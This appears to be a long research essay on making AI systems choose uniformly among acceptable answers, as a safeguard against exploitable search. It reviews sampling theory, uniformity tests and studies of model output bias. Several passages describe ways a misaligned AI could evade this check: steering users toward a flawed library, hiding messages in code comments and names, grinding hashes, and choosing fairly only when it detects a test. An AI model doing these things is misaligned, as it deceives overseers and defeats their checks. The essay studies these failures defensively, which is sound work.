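*Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* (Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, 1986) shows that, for a large class of problems, an efficient method of almost uniform sampling exists if and only if an efficient method of approximate counting does. For these problems, a clever sampler therefore can't avoid the difficulty of counting. The result covers problems in NP, meaning that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, that are also self-reducible, meaning that fixing the first step of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

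The fork example shows how sampling can be used to count. Someone who drew evenly from the four answers, without knowing how many there were, would find that about 3/4 of the draws went left at the first fork. About 2/3 of those would go left at the second fork, and about half of the remainder would go left at the last. Multiplying the three fractions gives 1/4, the share of a single answer, so there must be four answers. Following the more populated branch at each fork keeps the estimates accurate.

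How hard the counting is depends on how the set is defined. If an answer has to satisfy every condition on a list, even approximate counting is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method would also solve every problem in NP efficiently. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. But if an answer only has to fit at least one of several templates, each of which fixes some details and leaves the rest free, approximate counting can be done efficiently.

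It is also easy to draw evenly from such a collection of templates. The sampler picks a template in proportion to its size, fills in the free details at random, and counts how many templates the result fits. If it fits *k*, the sampler keeps it with probability 1/*k*. Suppose one template covers six programs, another covers four, and two programs fit both. Each shared program comes up twice as often as the others, but the sampler discards it half the time, so all eight programs are equally likely.

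Acceptance by tests is the hard kind, since a program has to pass every test. Overseers could switch to the easy kind by writing templates for the date module and accepting only programs that fit one of them. They could then draw a program themselves, without relying on the AI to choose fairly. However, the AI could no longer contribute a design that nobody had thought of, which is a large part of why people would ask it for a research plan.

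An AI can often find one acceptable answer quickly without being able to draw uniformly from all of them. In a network of one-way streets, finding some closed loop is easy, but finding one that visits every junction exactly once is NP-hard. Suppose each street is replaced with a long chain of small forks that rejoin, so that every street offers a huge number of routes. A loop through more streets then has vastly more versions than a shorter one, so a uniform draw over all loops would almost always return a version of the longest. An efficient uniform sampler would therefore solve the NP-hard problem.

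These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works for every set of a given kind, but a particular set may still be manageable. SAT solvers, which are programs that look for solutions to logical formulas, routinely handle formulas with many variables. No comparable tool exists for sets that only a person or a language model can recognize.

### Random hash constraints

Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998) showed in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle* that an NP oracle is enough for exactly uniform sampling in polynomial time. An NP oracle is an imaginary device that answers in one step whether a solution to any given problem in NP exists. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani had used one to sample almost uniformly, but they needed a stronger oracle, known as a Σ₂ᵖ oracle, to sample exactly uniformly. Bellare and colleagues also pointed out that a sampler needs at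 least NP power, because one that worked for every set whose members can be recognised would also reveal whether a set had any members.

Their method uses a hash function, a rule that assigns each possible answer to one of many cells as if at random. For an input of length *ℓ*, the method works as follows.

1. If there are at most 2*ℓ*² acceptable answers, the sampler lists them with the oracle's help and picks one at random.
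2. Otherwise, it looks for a hash function that leaves no more than 2*ℓ*² acceptable answers in any cell, and with high probability at least *ℓ*²/2 in every cell.
3. It picks a cell at random and lists the acceptable answers in it.
4. It picks a random number from 1 to 2*ℓ*² and returns the answer with that number. If the list is shorter than that, the run fails.

Allowing some runs to fail makes the result exactly uniform. Suppose one cell holds three acceptable answers and another holds one. Picking a cell at random and then an answer in it would return the lone answer half the time. If each cell instead has four numbered places, and a run fails when it picks an empty one, every answer has a chance of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and half of the runs fail. In the full method a run fails at most 80% of the time, so the chance of having no answer after twenty runs is at most about 1%.

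Pfau and Irving considered a related idea for AI systems, in which overseers would choose a random hash function that turns each answer into *k* bits and accept only answers whose bits are all zero. About one acceptable answer in 2ᵏ would meet this condition, and the AI could not predict which ones. By raising *k* until the reward starts to drop, overseers could also measure how many different ways there are to get a high reward for each query.

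They rejected the idea because no efficient algorithm can carry it out when *k* is large, and *k* might have to be in the thousands or more, since an AI could hide something in the spacing, comments and variable names of hundreds of lines of code. With *k* = 20, finding an answer by trial and error takes about a million tries, which is feasible if the program's tests run fast. With *k* = 1,000, it takes about 10³⁰¹ tries.

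A small *k* does little to constrain the AI if the hash covers the whole text. An AI that wants to use library C can write its module with C, then try about a million combinations of names and comments until one hashes to twenty zeros. Overseers could avoid this by hashing a standard form of the program, with names and comments removed. The AI would then have to change the design to meet the condition, and if there are only a few thousand designs, a *k* of around ten might be enough. This again requires a reliable way to group texts into designs.

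Hashing does work for logical formulas. Zeyen and colleagues describe UniGen3, a sampler that adds hash constraints to a formula and uses a SAT solver to find solutions. It provably either samples almost uniformly or returns nothing. But the added constraints grow with the square of the number of variables, which can make sampling from large formulas too slow.

### How could an outsider check that the choice is uniform?

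If overseers cannot sample from the set themselves, they might still let the AI choose and test whether it chooses uniformly. The usual measure of unevenness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probability of any group of answers and that group's probability under uniform sampling. At a distance of 0.1, some group of answers comes up ten percentage points more often than it would under uniform sampling.

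It takes on the order of √*n*/ε² samples to distinguish a uniform choice among *n* answers from one whose distance from uniform is more than ε. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) credits Paninski (2008) with proving that fewer samples are not enough, and shows that counting repeats is enough to reach this limit. Counting repeats works because any bias makes them more likely.

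For a million answers and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100,000 samples. If the choice is uniform, about 5,000 pairs of samples will be identical. If half of the answers are 20% more likely than they should be and the other half 20% less likely, the distance from uniform is exactly 0.1 and about 5,200 pairs will be identical. Chance moves the count by about 70 either way, so the difference is just large enough to detect. Bias spread evenly across the answers like this is the hardest kind to detect. If an AI gave one answer 10% of the time, that answer would appear about 10,000 times, and the bias would be obvious without a statistical test.

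By the formula in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017), reducing the chance of a wrong verdict from one in three to one in a million takes only about three and a half times as many samples. The main obstacle is the size of the set. A program with a thousand free bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ variants, and testing whether an AI chooses evenly among them at the same ε would take about 10¹⁵² samples. Testing the choice of library takes only a few hundred, because there are just three outcomes. Overseers can therefore check whether an AI chooses evenly among a small number of groups defined in advance, but not among all acceptable texts.

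All these samples also have to answer the same question. A real user asks for a date module once, so the overseers would have to repeat the request many thousands of times. An AI that recognized the repetition as a test could choose uniformly until the test ended.

### What if nobody knows how large the set is?

The repeat-counting test compares the number of repeats with the number expected from a uniform choice among *n* answers, so overseers must know *n* to use it. They usually don't know *n* when they can recognize acceptable answers but not list them. In *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Uniformity Testing*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) studied how to test whether a distribution is uniform over an unknown set. For *n* equally likely answers, their bound is about *n*^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) + √*n*/ε² samples, or roughly 300,000 for a million answers at ε = 0.1.

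That takes only three times the resources, but the test is less useful because it doesn't check which set the assistant is choosing from. An assistant that always recommends C passes, because it is uniform over a set with one member. So does one that chooses evenly among only the flawed programs. To learn anything from a pass, the overseers would also need an estimate of how many acceptable answers there are, which brings back the counting problem.

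When some of the AI's answers are unacceptable, testing also requires verification. If a fraction λ is acceptable, the simple approach is to verify every answer and test those that pass, which takes on the order of √*n*/(ε²λ) samples and as many verdicts. Black and Ye (2025), in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries*, proved that a tester can use fewer verdicts by collecting more samples and choosing which to verify. With a million acceptable answers, ε = 0.1 and half of the AI's output acceptable, the simple approach takes about 200,000 samples and 200,000 verdicts. The number of verdicts drops to about 40,000 with around a million samples, and to a few hundred with around 200 million. (These figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors.) This would be useful where the AI can produce answers easily but a human expert has to verify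 them.

### Testers that can narrow the choice

A tester can need far fewer samples if it is allowed to do more than observe the sampler's outputs. In *On Testing of Uniform Samplers*, Chakraborty and Meel (2019) built a tester called Barbarik for programs that sample solutions to logical formulas. Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (2020) say in *On Testing of Samplers* that solution sets with well over 2⁷⁰ members are not unusual.

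Barbarik tests a sampler by taking one solution from it and one from a second sampler that is known to be uniform. It then rewrites the formula so that only these two solutions remain, and runs the first sampler on the new formula many times. A uniform sampler returns each solution about half the time. If the sampler is far from uniform, its own solution is probably one that it returns too often, and the other is probably one that it returns too rarely, so the imbalance shows up quickly. The number of samples needed depends on how much unevenness the tester will tolerate, but not on the number of solutions. In Chakraborty and Meel's experiments, Barbarik accepted one of three samplers and rejected the other two.

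In the library example, overseers would ask the assistant for a module, get another from a trusted source, and then repeat the request, allowing only those two modules. This would keep the number of requests small however many programs were acceptable, but it has two requirements that are hard to meet for an AI.

It needs a trusted uniform sampler. This is reasonable for logical formulas, where a slow but reliable sampler can be used to certify a fast one. No such sampler exists for research plans or long programs, and if one did, overseers could use it instead of the AI's choice. A later version, Barbarik3, requires even more. In *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (2023), its reference sampler first converts the formula into a form from which it can draw exact samples and read off exact probabilities. If people could convert a set of acceptable answers this way, they could sample from it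 directly, so it would not be a set they can only recognise.

The test also assumes that the sampler treats the narrowed choice as it treated the original one. If it returns one solution three times as often as another when choosing among all the solutions, it must keep that ratio when only those two are left. Chakraborty and Meel called this the non-adversarial assumption, and Meel and colleagues renamed it subquery consistency. They think it plausible for ordinary samplers, since Barbarik rejected some of them, but they know of no way to test it. A misaligned AI could easily violate it by choosing fairly whenever someone offered it two modules but recommending C when the request was open.

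Even for ordinary software, passing one test is weak evidence of uniformity. Zeyen and colleagues ran five statistical tests on seven samplers and concluded, contrary to earlier studies, that only UniGen3 was uniform. SPUR failed despite a mathematical guarantee of uniformity, which applies to the algorithm and doesn't rule out bugs in the program. CMSGen also failed, although its developers had adjusted the settings of a SAT solver until it passed Barbarik, a uniformity test. None of these failures involved deception. Training an AI against a single uniformity test would repeat what happened with CMSGen, but with a much more capable system that could exploit whatever the test doesn't measure.

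Zeyen and colleagues use a generator that alternates between one and zero to show why a single test is not enough. The generator passes a test that compares the number of ones and zeros, although anyone can predict its next output. Similarly, an AI could choose each answer equally often overall while its choices still depended on what it knows.

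## How evenly do today's models choose among acceptable answers?

Even choice is easiest to test when a task has few enough acceptable answers for researchers to list them all. Nobody disputes what belongs in the set, so any unevenness comes from how the model chooses. On such tasks, current models repeatedly choose the same few answers, even when told to choose at random.

### Puzzles with several correct solutions

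Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, compared people with three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They wrote 270 puzzles, each with 3 to 8 correct solutions, and analyzed answers from 521 adults in the United States. The main test used 100 of the puzzles, 20 of each kind:

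- **Arithmetic:** combine four numbers to make 24.
- **Maze:** find a shortest path from start to goal.
- **Rooks:** place rooks on a board with forbidden squares so that no two share a row or column.
- **Minesweeper:** name a hidden cell that must be safe, or one that must contain a mine.
- **Sudoku:** name an empty cell where a given digit can legally go.

For this test, 104 people attempted all 100 puzzles, and each model answered every puzzle 100 times. Wang and colleagues kept only the correct answers, about 90% of the people's and at least 98% of the models', so the results describe which solution a solver picks rather than how often it succeeds. Even for these puzzles, they had to decide what counts as one answer. For example, they treated *a* − (*b* − *c*) and *a* − *b* + *c* as the same arithmetic solution but counted every path through a maze separately.

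Their main measure is normalized entropy, which is the entropy of the answers divided by the maximum possible for that number of solutions. It is 0 if a solver always gives the same solution and 1 if it gives every solution equally often.

| Puzzle | People | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Rooks | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
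| Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

If a puzzle has four solutions, and a solver has one favorite and gives the other three equally often, a score of 0.82 means the favorite comes up 58% of the time. The models' average scores correspond to a favorite that comes up 82% of the time for Claude, 84% for Gemini and 91% for GPT. GPT's score of 0.02 on Sudoku corresponds to more than 99%.

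The human scores come from a group in which each person answered once, while a model's scores come from repeated calls to one system. A group can give varied answers even if each member would always give the same one, so the study doesn't show that any individual chooses evenly. But a group is the relevant comparison for exploitable search, because when ten thousand programmers ask one assistant which library to use, its most common answer replaces decisions they would have made separately.

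Using models from several companies would restore only some of the variety. Two models had the same most common solution on 54% to 68% of the puzzles, depending on the pair, and GPT and Claude had the same one on 95% of the Sudoku puzzles. Each model agreed with the people on 43% of the puzzles.

### What changed the models' choices?

Small changes in presentation had large effects on the models. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues drew gold outlines around roughly half of the correct cells and an equal number of incorrect ones, without explaining the outlines. Nearly all the solutions the models then gave were outlined. The share of outlined answers rose by 94% to 100% of the largest possible increase, compared with 44% for people.

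The researchers also flipped Sudoku and Minesweeper boards, which moves the solutions without changing the puzzle. After mapping the answers back to the original board, they measured how far the choices had shifted. The total variation distance averaged 0.92 for GPT, 0.80 for Claude and 0.68 for Gemini, but only 0.21 for people. When the boards were upside down, GPT's answers had almost no overlap with its original ones. The models seem to pick a cell largely by where it appears on the board.

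People were more sensitive than the models to a puzzle they had just solved. People's answers to two consecutive puzzles were more closely related than a model's answers to the same two, even though the models saw both puzzles in one image.

Prompting and extra reasoning made little difference. Wang and colleagues told the models to answer as a human participant would, and separately raised the reasoning effort from low to medium. Neither change altered a model's average distance from the human distribution by more than 0.02, and entropy generally fell slightly. More reasoning effort made Claude's choices more varied on mazes and less varied on Sudoku.

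Wang and colleagues point out that they tested small puzzles whose solutions they could list, at the models' default sampling settings, with one human-persona prompt and two levels of effort. The models might behave differently on research plans or long programs. The prompt also asked for "the first correct answer that comes to mind" and didn't ask the models to spread their choices.

### Asking for a random choice

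In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 200 separate times for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families also favored particular numbers between 1 and 100, though not always the same ones.

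Newer models have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested how well 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, sample from 15 probability distributions. They asked for one number at a time and collected 1,000 numbers for each distribution. Ten models failed the statistical test on all 15 distributions, and the other passed on only one distribution.

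With 1,000 samples, such a test can detect deviations too small to matter, but many of the deviations here were large. When the task was to draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1, a typical model's answers would have to move by about 0.15 on average to match a uniform distribution. For a model that always answered 0.5, that average would be 0.25.

The models did somewhat better when they produced all 1,000 numbers in one reply, where they could take their earlier numbers into account. The best model then passed 40% of the tests, and the median model passed 7%. This improvement helps little with exploitable search, because different users' requests arrive in separate conversations.

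Zhao and colleagues also tested random choice within larger tasks. They asked six models to write medical multiple-choice questions and to place the correct answer in position A, B, C or D with equal probability. Every position is acceptable, so the task is a simple case of the uniform-sampling requirement. All six models failed. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, put the correct answer at C 54.6% of the time and at A only 4.5% of the time. In another task, the models had to describe people wearing coats in seven equally common colors, and Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

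The models may still be able to describe the right distribution. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five target distributions over a few options. When they asked for one draw at a time, the average distance from the target was at least 0.43 with each of eight prompts. When they asked the model to write down the probabilities or a list of example draws, the distance was 0.03.

When there are only a few acceptable answers, an overseer could ask the model to list them and then use an ordinary random number generator to pick one. However, the model could leave some acceptable answers off its list.

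### Why doesn't ordinary training produce an even choice?

Much of the unevenness appears when developers turn a base model into an assistant. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that a model would give each number in a range, which avoids sampling noise. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models where both gave usable answers, the tuned model was less uniform.

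When choosing numbers from 1 to 30, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B had a distance from uniform of 0.135, while the tuned version had a distance of 0.966, almost the maximum of 0.967. The prompts differed in that only the base models saw two worked examples. Still, the calculation shows that the unevenness is in the model's own probabilities. A common setting that excludes unlikely tokens increased the distance by a median of only 0.035.

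Jang and colleagues followed one open model, OLMo 2, through its training. The base model's average distance from a set of target distributions was 0.24. This distance rose to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. A version of Qwen2.5 that received much more training on text and code, but no instruction tuning, was about as even as its base model, so not all further training has this effect.

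The last stage of OLMo 2's training used a reward that does not depend on how evenly the model chooses among correct answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, write out the objective for the case where a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The expected reward is then the total probability of the correct answers. If libraries A, B and C are all correct answers, an assistant that recommends each a third of the time has an expected reward of 1, and so does one that always recommends C or divides its recommendations among the three in any other way.

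Ma and colleagues go further and claim that, without an entropy bonus, every optimal solution puts all its probability on one answer. Their proof shows only that such a solution exists. An even split among the three libraries is also optimal, so the objective does not require the model to favor one.

Training can make a model favor some acceptable answers over others. In the simplest case, the model has a separate adjustable score for each answer, and the answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Each update raises the score of an acceptable answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so common answers gain more than rare ones.

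Suppose a model starts by recommending A 12% of the time, B 8%, C 60% and something unacceptable 20%. By the time training has reduced unacceptable answers to 1%, C's share has risen to about 92% and A's has fallen below 5%. If training continued forever, the model would recommend C every time, although the reward never favored C over A or B. Real models do not have a separate score for each answer, so the effect could be weaker or stronger in them.

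Ma and colleagues found that probability became more concentrated during training with automatically checked answers. The average confidence of Qwen3-8B rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. But they measured this on competition problems with a single correct answer each, so it doesn't show directly that the model narrowed its choice among correct answers. In OLMo 2, most of the increase in unevenness came before this stage of training. Giving every correct answer the same reward may therefore be a better explanation for why training leaves an existing favorite in place than for where that favorite came from.

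Methods that aim at a uniform target, such as GFlowNets, would remove this indifference. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, is not a practical substitute. Jang and colleagues estimate that in one case GPT-4o would need a temperature of about 17 to produce a 70–30 split, but the service allows at most 2. High temperatures also produce more invalid answers.

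### Can a model learn to sample?

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to draw numbers from known distributions and compared two training methods. In the first, they calculated each possible next token's probability under the target distribution and trained the model to match those probabilities. For a uniform target, this is the same as sampling by counting. In the second, they drew many numbers from the target distribution and trained the model on them.

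We could not apply either method directly to date modules, because the first requires a count of the acceptable programs and the second requires someone who can already sample them uniformly. The training would help with open-ended work only if a model that learned to sample numbers also got better at sampling other things.

Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. On 12 kinds of distribution absent from the training data, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. Some of these were quite unlike the training examples, such as a distribution with four separate peaks. Baldelli and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 102 open-ended requests, such as asking for a random city. The share of distinct answers rose in eight of the 12 models. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the first method raised it from 7% to 49%. The share fell in three of the smaller models.

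The results on multiple-choice questions were mixed. After the first kind of training, GPT-OSS-20B placed correct answers much more evenly, and its distance from uniform fell from 0.17 to 0.06, but far fewer of its outputs were usable questions. Llama 3.2 3B placed correct answers less evenly, and its distance rose from 0.07 to 0.19. Many of the models also became worse at arithmetic reasoning.

This is good evidence that poor sampling is not a fixed limitation of language models, at least up to 27 billion parameters, the size of the largest model tested. It is weaker evidence that training can produce the even choice the safeguard needs, because a model can name more distinct cities without being equally likely to name each one, and none of the tests involved choosing between designs with different consequences.

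### Is an uneven choice a sign of a hidden objective?

Models in these studies favor some answers for no apparent purpose. Nobody gains when a model answers 42 or picks a Sudoku cell because of its position on the board. An assistant that always recommends C might have the same kind of harmless bias.

Harmless favorites make a hidden objective harder to detect. Suppose one assistant in a thousand is misaligned and always recommends C, while every other assistant always recommends a harmless favorite that is equally likely to be A, B or C. An overseer who sees an assistant recommend C every time should raise the probability that it is misaligned from 0.1% to only about 0.3%, because a third of the harmless assistants do the same.

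If harmless assistants chose evenly among three libraries, one would recommend C 20 times in a row only about once in 3.5 billion attempts, so such a run would be very strong evidence of a problem. The overseer would still need to find out whether a hidden objective or a sampling fault caused it.

If library C has an unreported flaw, a model's unintentional habit of choosing C can do the same damage as a deliberate choice, and an attacker who learns of the habit will know to study C.

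## What if acceptability comes in degrees?

Uniform sampling requires classifying each answer as acceptable or not, but most scores are graded. For example, reviewers rate research plans out of ten, and programmers measure how fast a program runs. In Pfau and Irving's definition of exploitable search, the visible reward can be any number from 0 to 1. A graded score ranks the answers but doesn't determine how good an answer must be to be acceptable. Overseers have to choose that threshold themselves, or use a rule that needs no acceptable set and makes better answers more likely to be chosen.

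Suppose a request has 10 possible answers with a quality score of 1.0, 100 with a score of 0.9, 1,000 with a score of 0.8 and 10,000 with a score of 0.7. The table shows the share of draws that come from each tier under three rules: sampling uniformly above a cutoff, sampling in proportion to the score, and sampling in proportion to an exponential of the score.

| Rule | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Average quality |
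|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, cutoff 0.9 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Uniform, cutoff 0.8 | 0.9% | 9.0% | 90.1% | 0 | 0.81 |
| Uniform, cutoff 0.7 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.0% | 90.0% | 0.71 |
| In proportion to the score | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% | 88.6% | 0.713 |
| Exponential, β = 0.05 | 15.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% | 37.2% | 0.81 |

### Uniform sampling above a cutoff

With a cutoff *t*, every answer that scores at least *t* is acceptable. If 10 answers score 1.0 and 100 score 0.9, a cutoff of 0.9 accepts all 110, and their average quality is about 0.91.

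The average stays close to the cutoff because the answers just above it outnumber all the better ones. Reducing the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore lowers average quality by about 0.1, even though the best answers are still in the set. It also raises the free choice from 6.8 bits among 110 answers to 10.1 bits among 1,110. A cutoff of 0.7 raises it to 13.4 bits. An AI that broke the rule would have that much more room to hide a message or serve a hidden objective.

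When an AI chooses uniformly among acceptable answers, lowering the cutoff can make harm more or less likely. If the only flawed answer is one of the ten best, lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the probability of choosing it from 1 in 110 to 1 in 1,110. If the flaws are mostly in the weaker answers, lowering the cutoff can raise the probability of choosing a flawed one.

Real sets can grow just as quickly. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) trained models to propose drug-like molecules and counted the distinct molecules that scored above a threshold. In one setting, their method found 7,371 molecules above 0.80 but only 1,580 above 0.85, while an existing method found 5,695 and 418. These counts include only what each search found within 10,000 score evaluations, so the full sets may be much larger. Still,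 raising the cutoff by 0.05 divided the count by about 5 for their method and 14 for the existing one.

A cutoff turns the graded score into a pass-or-fail reward. This kind of reward doesn't favor choosing evenly among the passing answers over choosing unevenly, as *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) also notes.

### Sampling in proportion to the score

Overseers can avoid a cutoff by giving each answer *y* the probability *R*(*y*)/*Z*, where *R*(*y*) is its score and *Z* is the sum of all the scores. In the example, *Z* is 7,900, so each of the best answers has a probability of 1/7,900 and each of the weakest has a probability of 0.7/7,900.

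The average quality is 0.713, barely better than the 0.711 from choosing uniformly among all 11,110 answers. A perfect answer is only about 1.4 times as likely to be chosen as one of quality 0.7, and there are a thousand times as many answers of quality 0.7. The rule also sets no minimum quality. If the request had another million answers of quality 0.1, they would be chosen 93% of the time, and the average would fall to about 0.14.

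This rule is easiest to justify when the score is a probability of acceptance. Suppose overseers draw an answer uniformly, show it to a judge who accepts it with probability equal to its score, and repeat until the judge accepts one. Each answer's chance of being chosen is then proportional to its score. In this case, the average is poor because a judge who accepts 70% of the weakest answers hardly filters them out.

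#### Generative flow networks

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced GFlowNets, which build an answer step by step. The method treats partial answers as junctions in a network of pipes. Each complete answer is an outlet, and the flow out of it equals its score. Training adjusts the estimated flows until the flow into each junction equals the flow out. If the generator then chooses each step in proportion to that step's flow, it reaches each answer with probability *R*(*y*)/*Z*. With yes-or-no scores, this gives the same result as sampling by counting.

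The network also corrects for answers that have more than one route. A chemist can build the same molecule by adding its atoms in different orders. Suppose molecule X has two routes, molecule Y has one, and both score 1. Counting routes would make X twice as likely as Y. In a flow network the two routes merge at X, so each molecule has a probability of one half. Bengio and colleagues show that without this correction, large molecules can become exponentially more likely than small ones because they have more routes. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning has the same bias.

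Language models write from left to right, so they can generate each text in only one way. But the same design can be written as many different texts, and a GFlowNet that treats each text as a separate outcome will still favor the design that can be written in the most ways.

#### Inverse probability scaling

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an answer partly according to how often the model already gives it. Sinha and colleagues cancel this effect by dividing each answer's reward by its current probability. In a simplified model where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, the parameter for *y* changes at the rate *R*(*y*) − *p*(*y*)*Z*, where *R*(*y*) is the answer's reward, *p*(*y*) is its current probability, and *Z* is the sum of all answers' rewards. The parameter rises if *p*(*y*) is below *R*(*y*)/*Z*, falls if it is above, and stops changing when the two are equal.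 If no reward is negative, the model at that point samples answers in proportion to their rewards.

On three kinds of reasoning problem with known sets of valid answers, models trained with inverse probability scaling found 44%, 90% and 61% of the valid answers. Models trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that compares several answers to the same query, found 16%, 32% and 10%. This is good evidence that inverse probability scaling helps models find more of the valid answers, but not that they choose evenly among them.

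The method estimates an answer's probability by counting how often it occurs in a small group of samples, such as 16. If 16 long programs all differ in wording, each has an estimated probability of 1/16, so the scaling changes nothing. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) counts nearby answers instead of identical ones. In a navigation task with four equally good regions, GRPO sent every path to one region, while the density-aware method sent 24% to 26% of paths to each but earned a lower average reward. Using this method on programs would require a measure of which differences between them matter, which is the grouping problem again.

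#### Why weak answers matter less in drug discovery

Bengio and colleagues designed their method for tasks where a laboratory tests a whole batch of molecules. The score is a quickly computed prediction that may be wrong, so a varied batch is useful, and a weak candidate uses up only one test. *Generative Flow Networks for Model Adaptation in Digital Twins of Natural Systems* (2026) uses the method similarly, to keep several plausible models when the observations are too sparse to single out one. By contrast, a programmer who asks for a date module gets only one draw and uses it.

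Developers can make the rule more selective by raising the scores to a power. In the example, sampling in proportion to the sixteenth power of the score gives an average of about 0.81, but the scores don't determine which power to use.

### Exponential weighting

Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference distribution. They maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This means that the quantity

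*R*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

has the same value for every answer, where π(*y*) is the model's probability and π₀(*y*) is the reference probability. Solving for π(*y*) gives

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β)/*Z*,

where *Z* now makes these probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same result and shows that the KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a term that favors answers common in the reference. With a uniform reference the second term is constant, which leaves maximum-entropy training.

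With a uniform reference and β = 0.05, each drop of 0.1 in quality makes an individual answer about 7.4 times less likely. But each tier has ten times as many answers as the one above it, so weaker tiers are still drawn more often overall. The average quality is about 0.81, the same as with a cutoff of 0.8.

The two distributions differ in ways that matter for safety. The exponential rule returns answers of quality 0.7 in 37% of draws, while the cutoff excludes them. The exponential rule also returns each of the ten best answers in 1.5% of draws, against 0.09% with the cutoff. It therefore offers less protection if one of those ten has a hidden flaw, even though its entropy is higher, at about 11.5 bits against 10.1.

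Results are also sensitive to β. The average quality is 0.99 at β = 0.02 and 0.74 at β = 0.1. The change happens around β = 0.043, where lower tiers' larger number of answers offsets their lower weight, so all four tiers receive equal shares. To choose β sensibly, overseers would need to know how quickly the number of answers grows as quality falls, which they seldom know.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the KL penalty prevents a model from collapsing onto a few answers, because every answer in the reference keeps some probability. But that probability can be so small that the ten best answers in the example receive 93% of the draws at β = 0.02.

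#### The reference distribution

Under this rule, equally good answers are equally likely only if they were equally likely in the reference distribution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) points out that two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference, just as they do when a verifier filters a model's proposals. The paper also shows that when a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, which is called self-distillation, even the optimal result can favor common correct answers more than the reference did.

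The obvious alternative is a reference that is uniform over all possible texts, but then useless texts would be drawn far more often than good ones. At β = 0.05, an answer with a score of 1 has as much weight as about 485 million texts with a score of 0, and there are more strings of seven lowercase letters than that. Developers could make β smaller for longer texts, but this would concentrate the draws on the very best answers. They could also make the reference uniform over a set of reasonable answers, but then they would have to define that set.

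### Does the scale of the scores matter?

Two scales can rank the answers identically and still give different results. The table shows what happens in the example when overseers relabel the scores. The averages all use the original quality, so they are comparable.

| New labels | Cutoff at the 0.8 tier | In proportion | Exponential, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
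| Subtract 0.7 from each | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Double each | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Share of answers that score no higher | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

A cutoff uses only the ranking, provided that overseers relabel the cutoff along with the scores. Sampling in proportion to the scores requires a meaningful zero, since subtracting 0.7 from every score removes the weakest tier. Exponential weighting doesn't depend on the zero, but it needs a meaningful unit, because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β.

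Many reward models have no meaningful zero. Developers commonly train them on pairs of answers that people have compared, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding a constant to every score for a query therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024, *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*). If an AI sampled answers in proportion to their scores, the probabilities would depend on that arbitrary constant, and the method would fail if some scores were negative.

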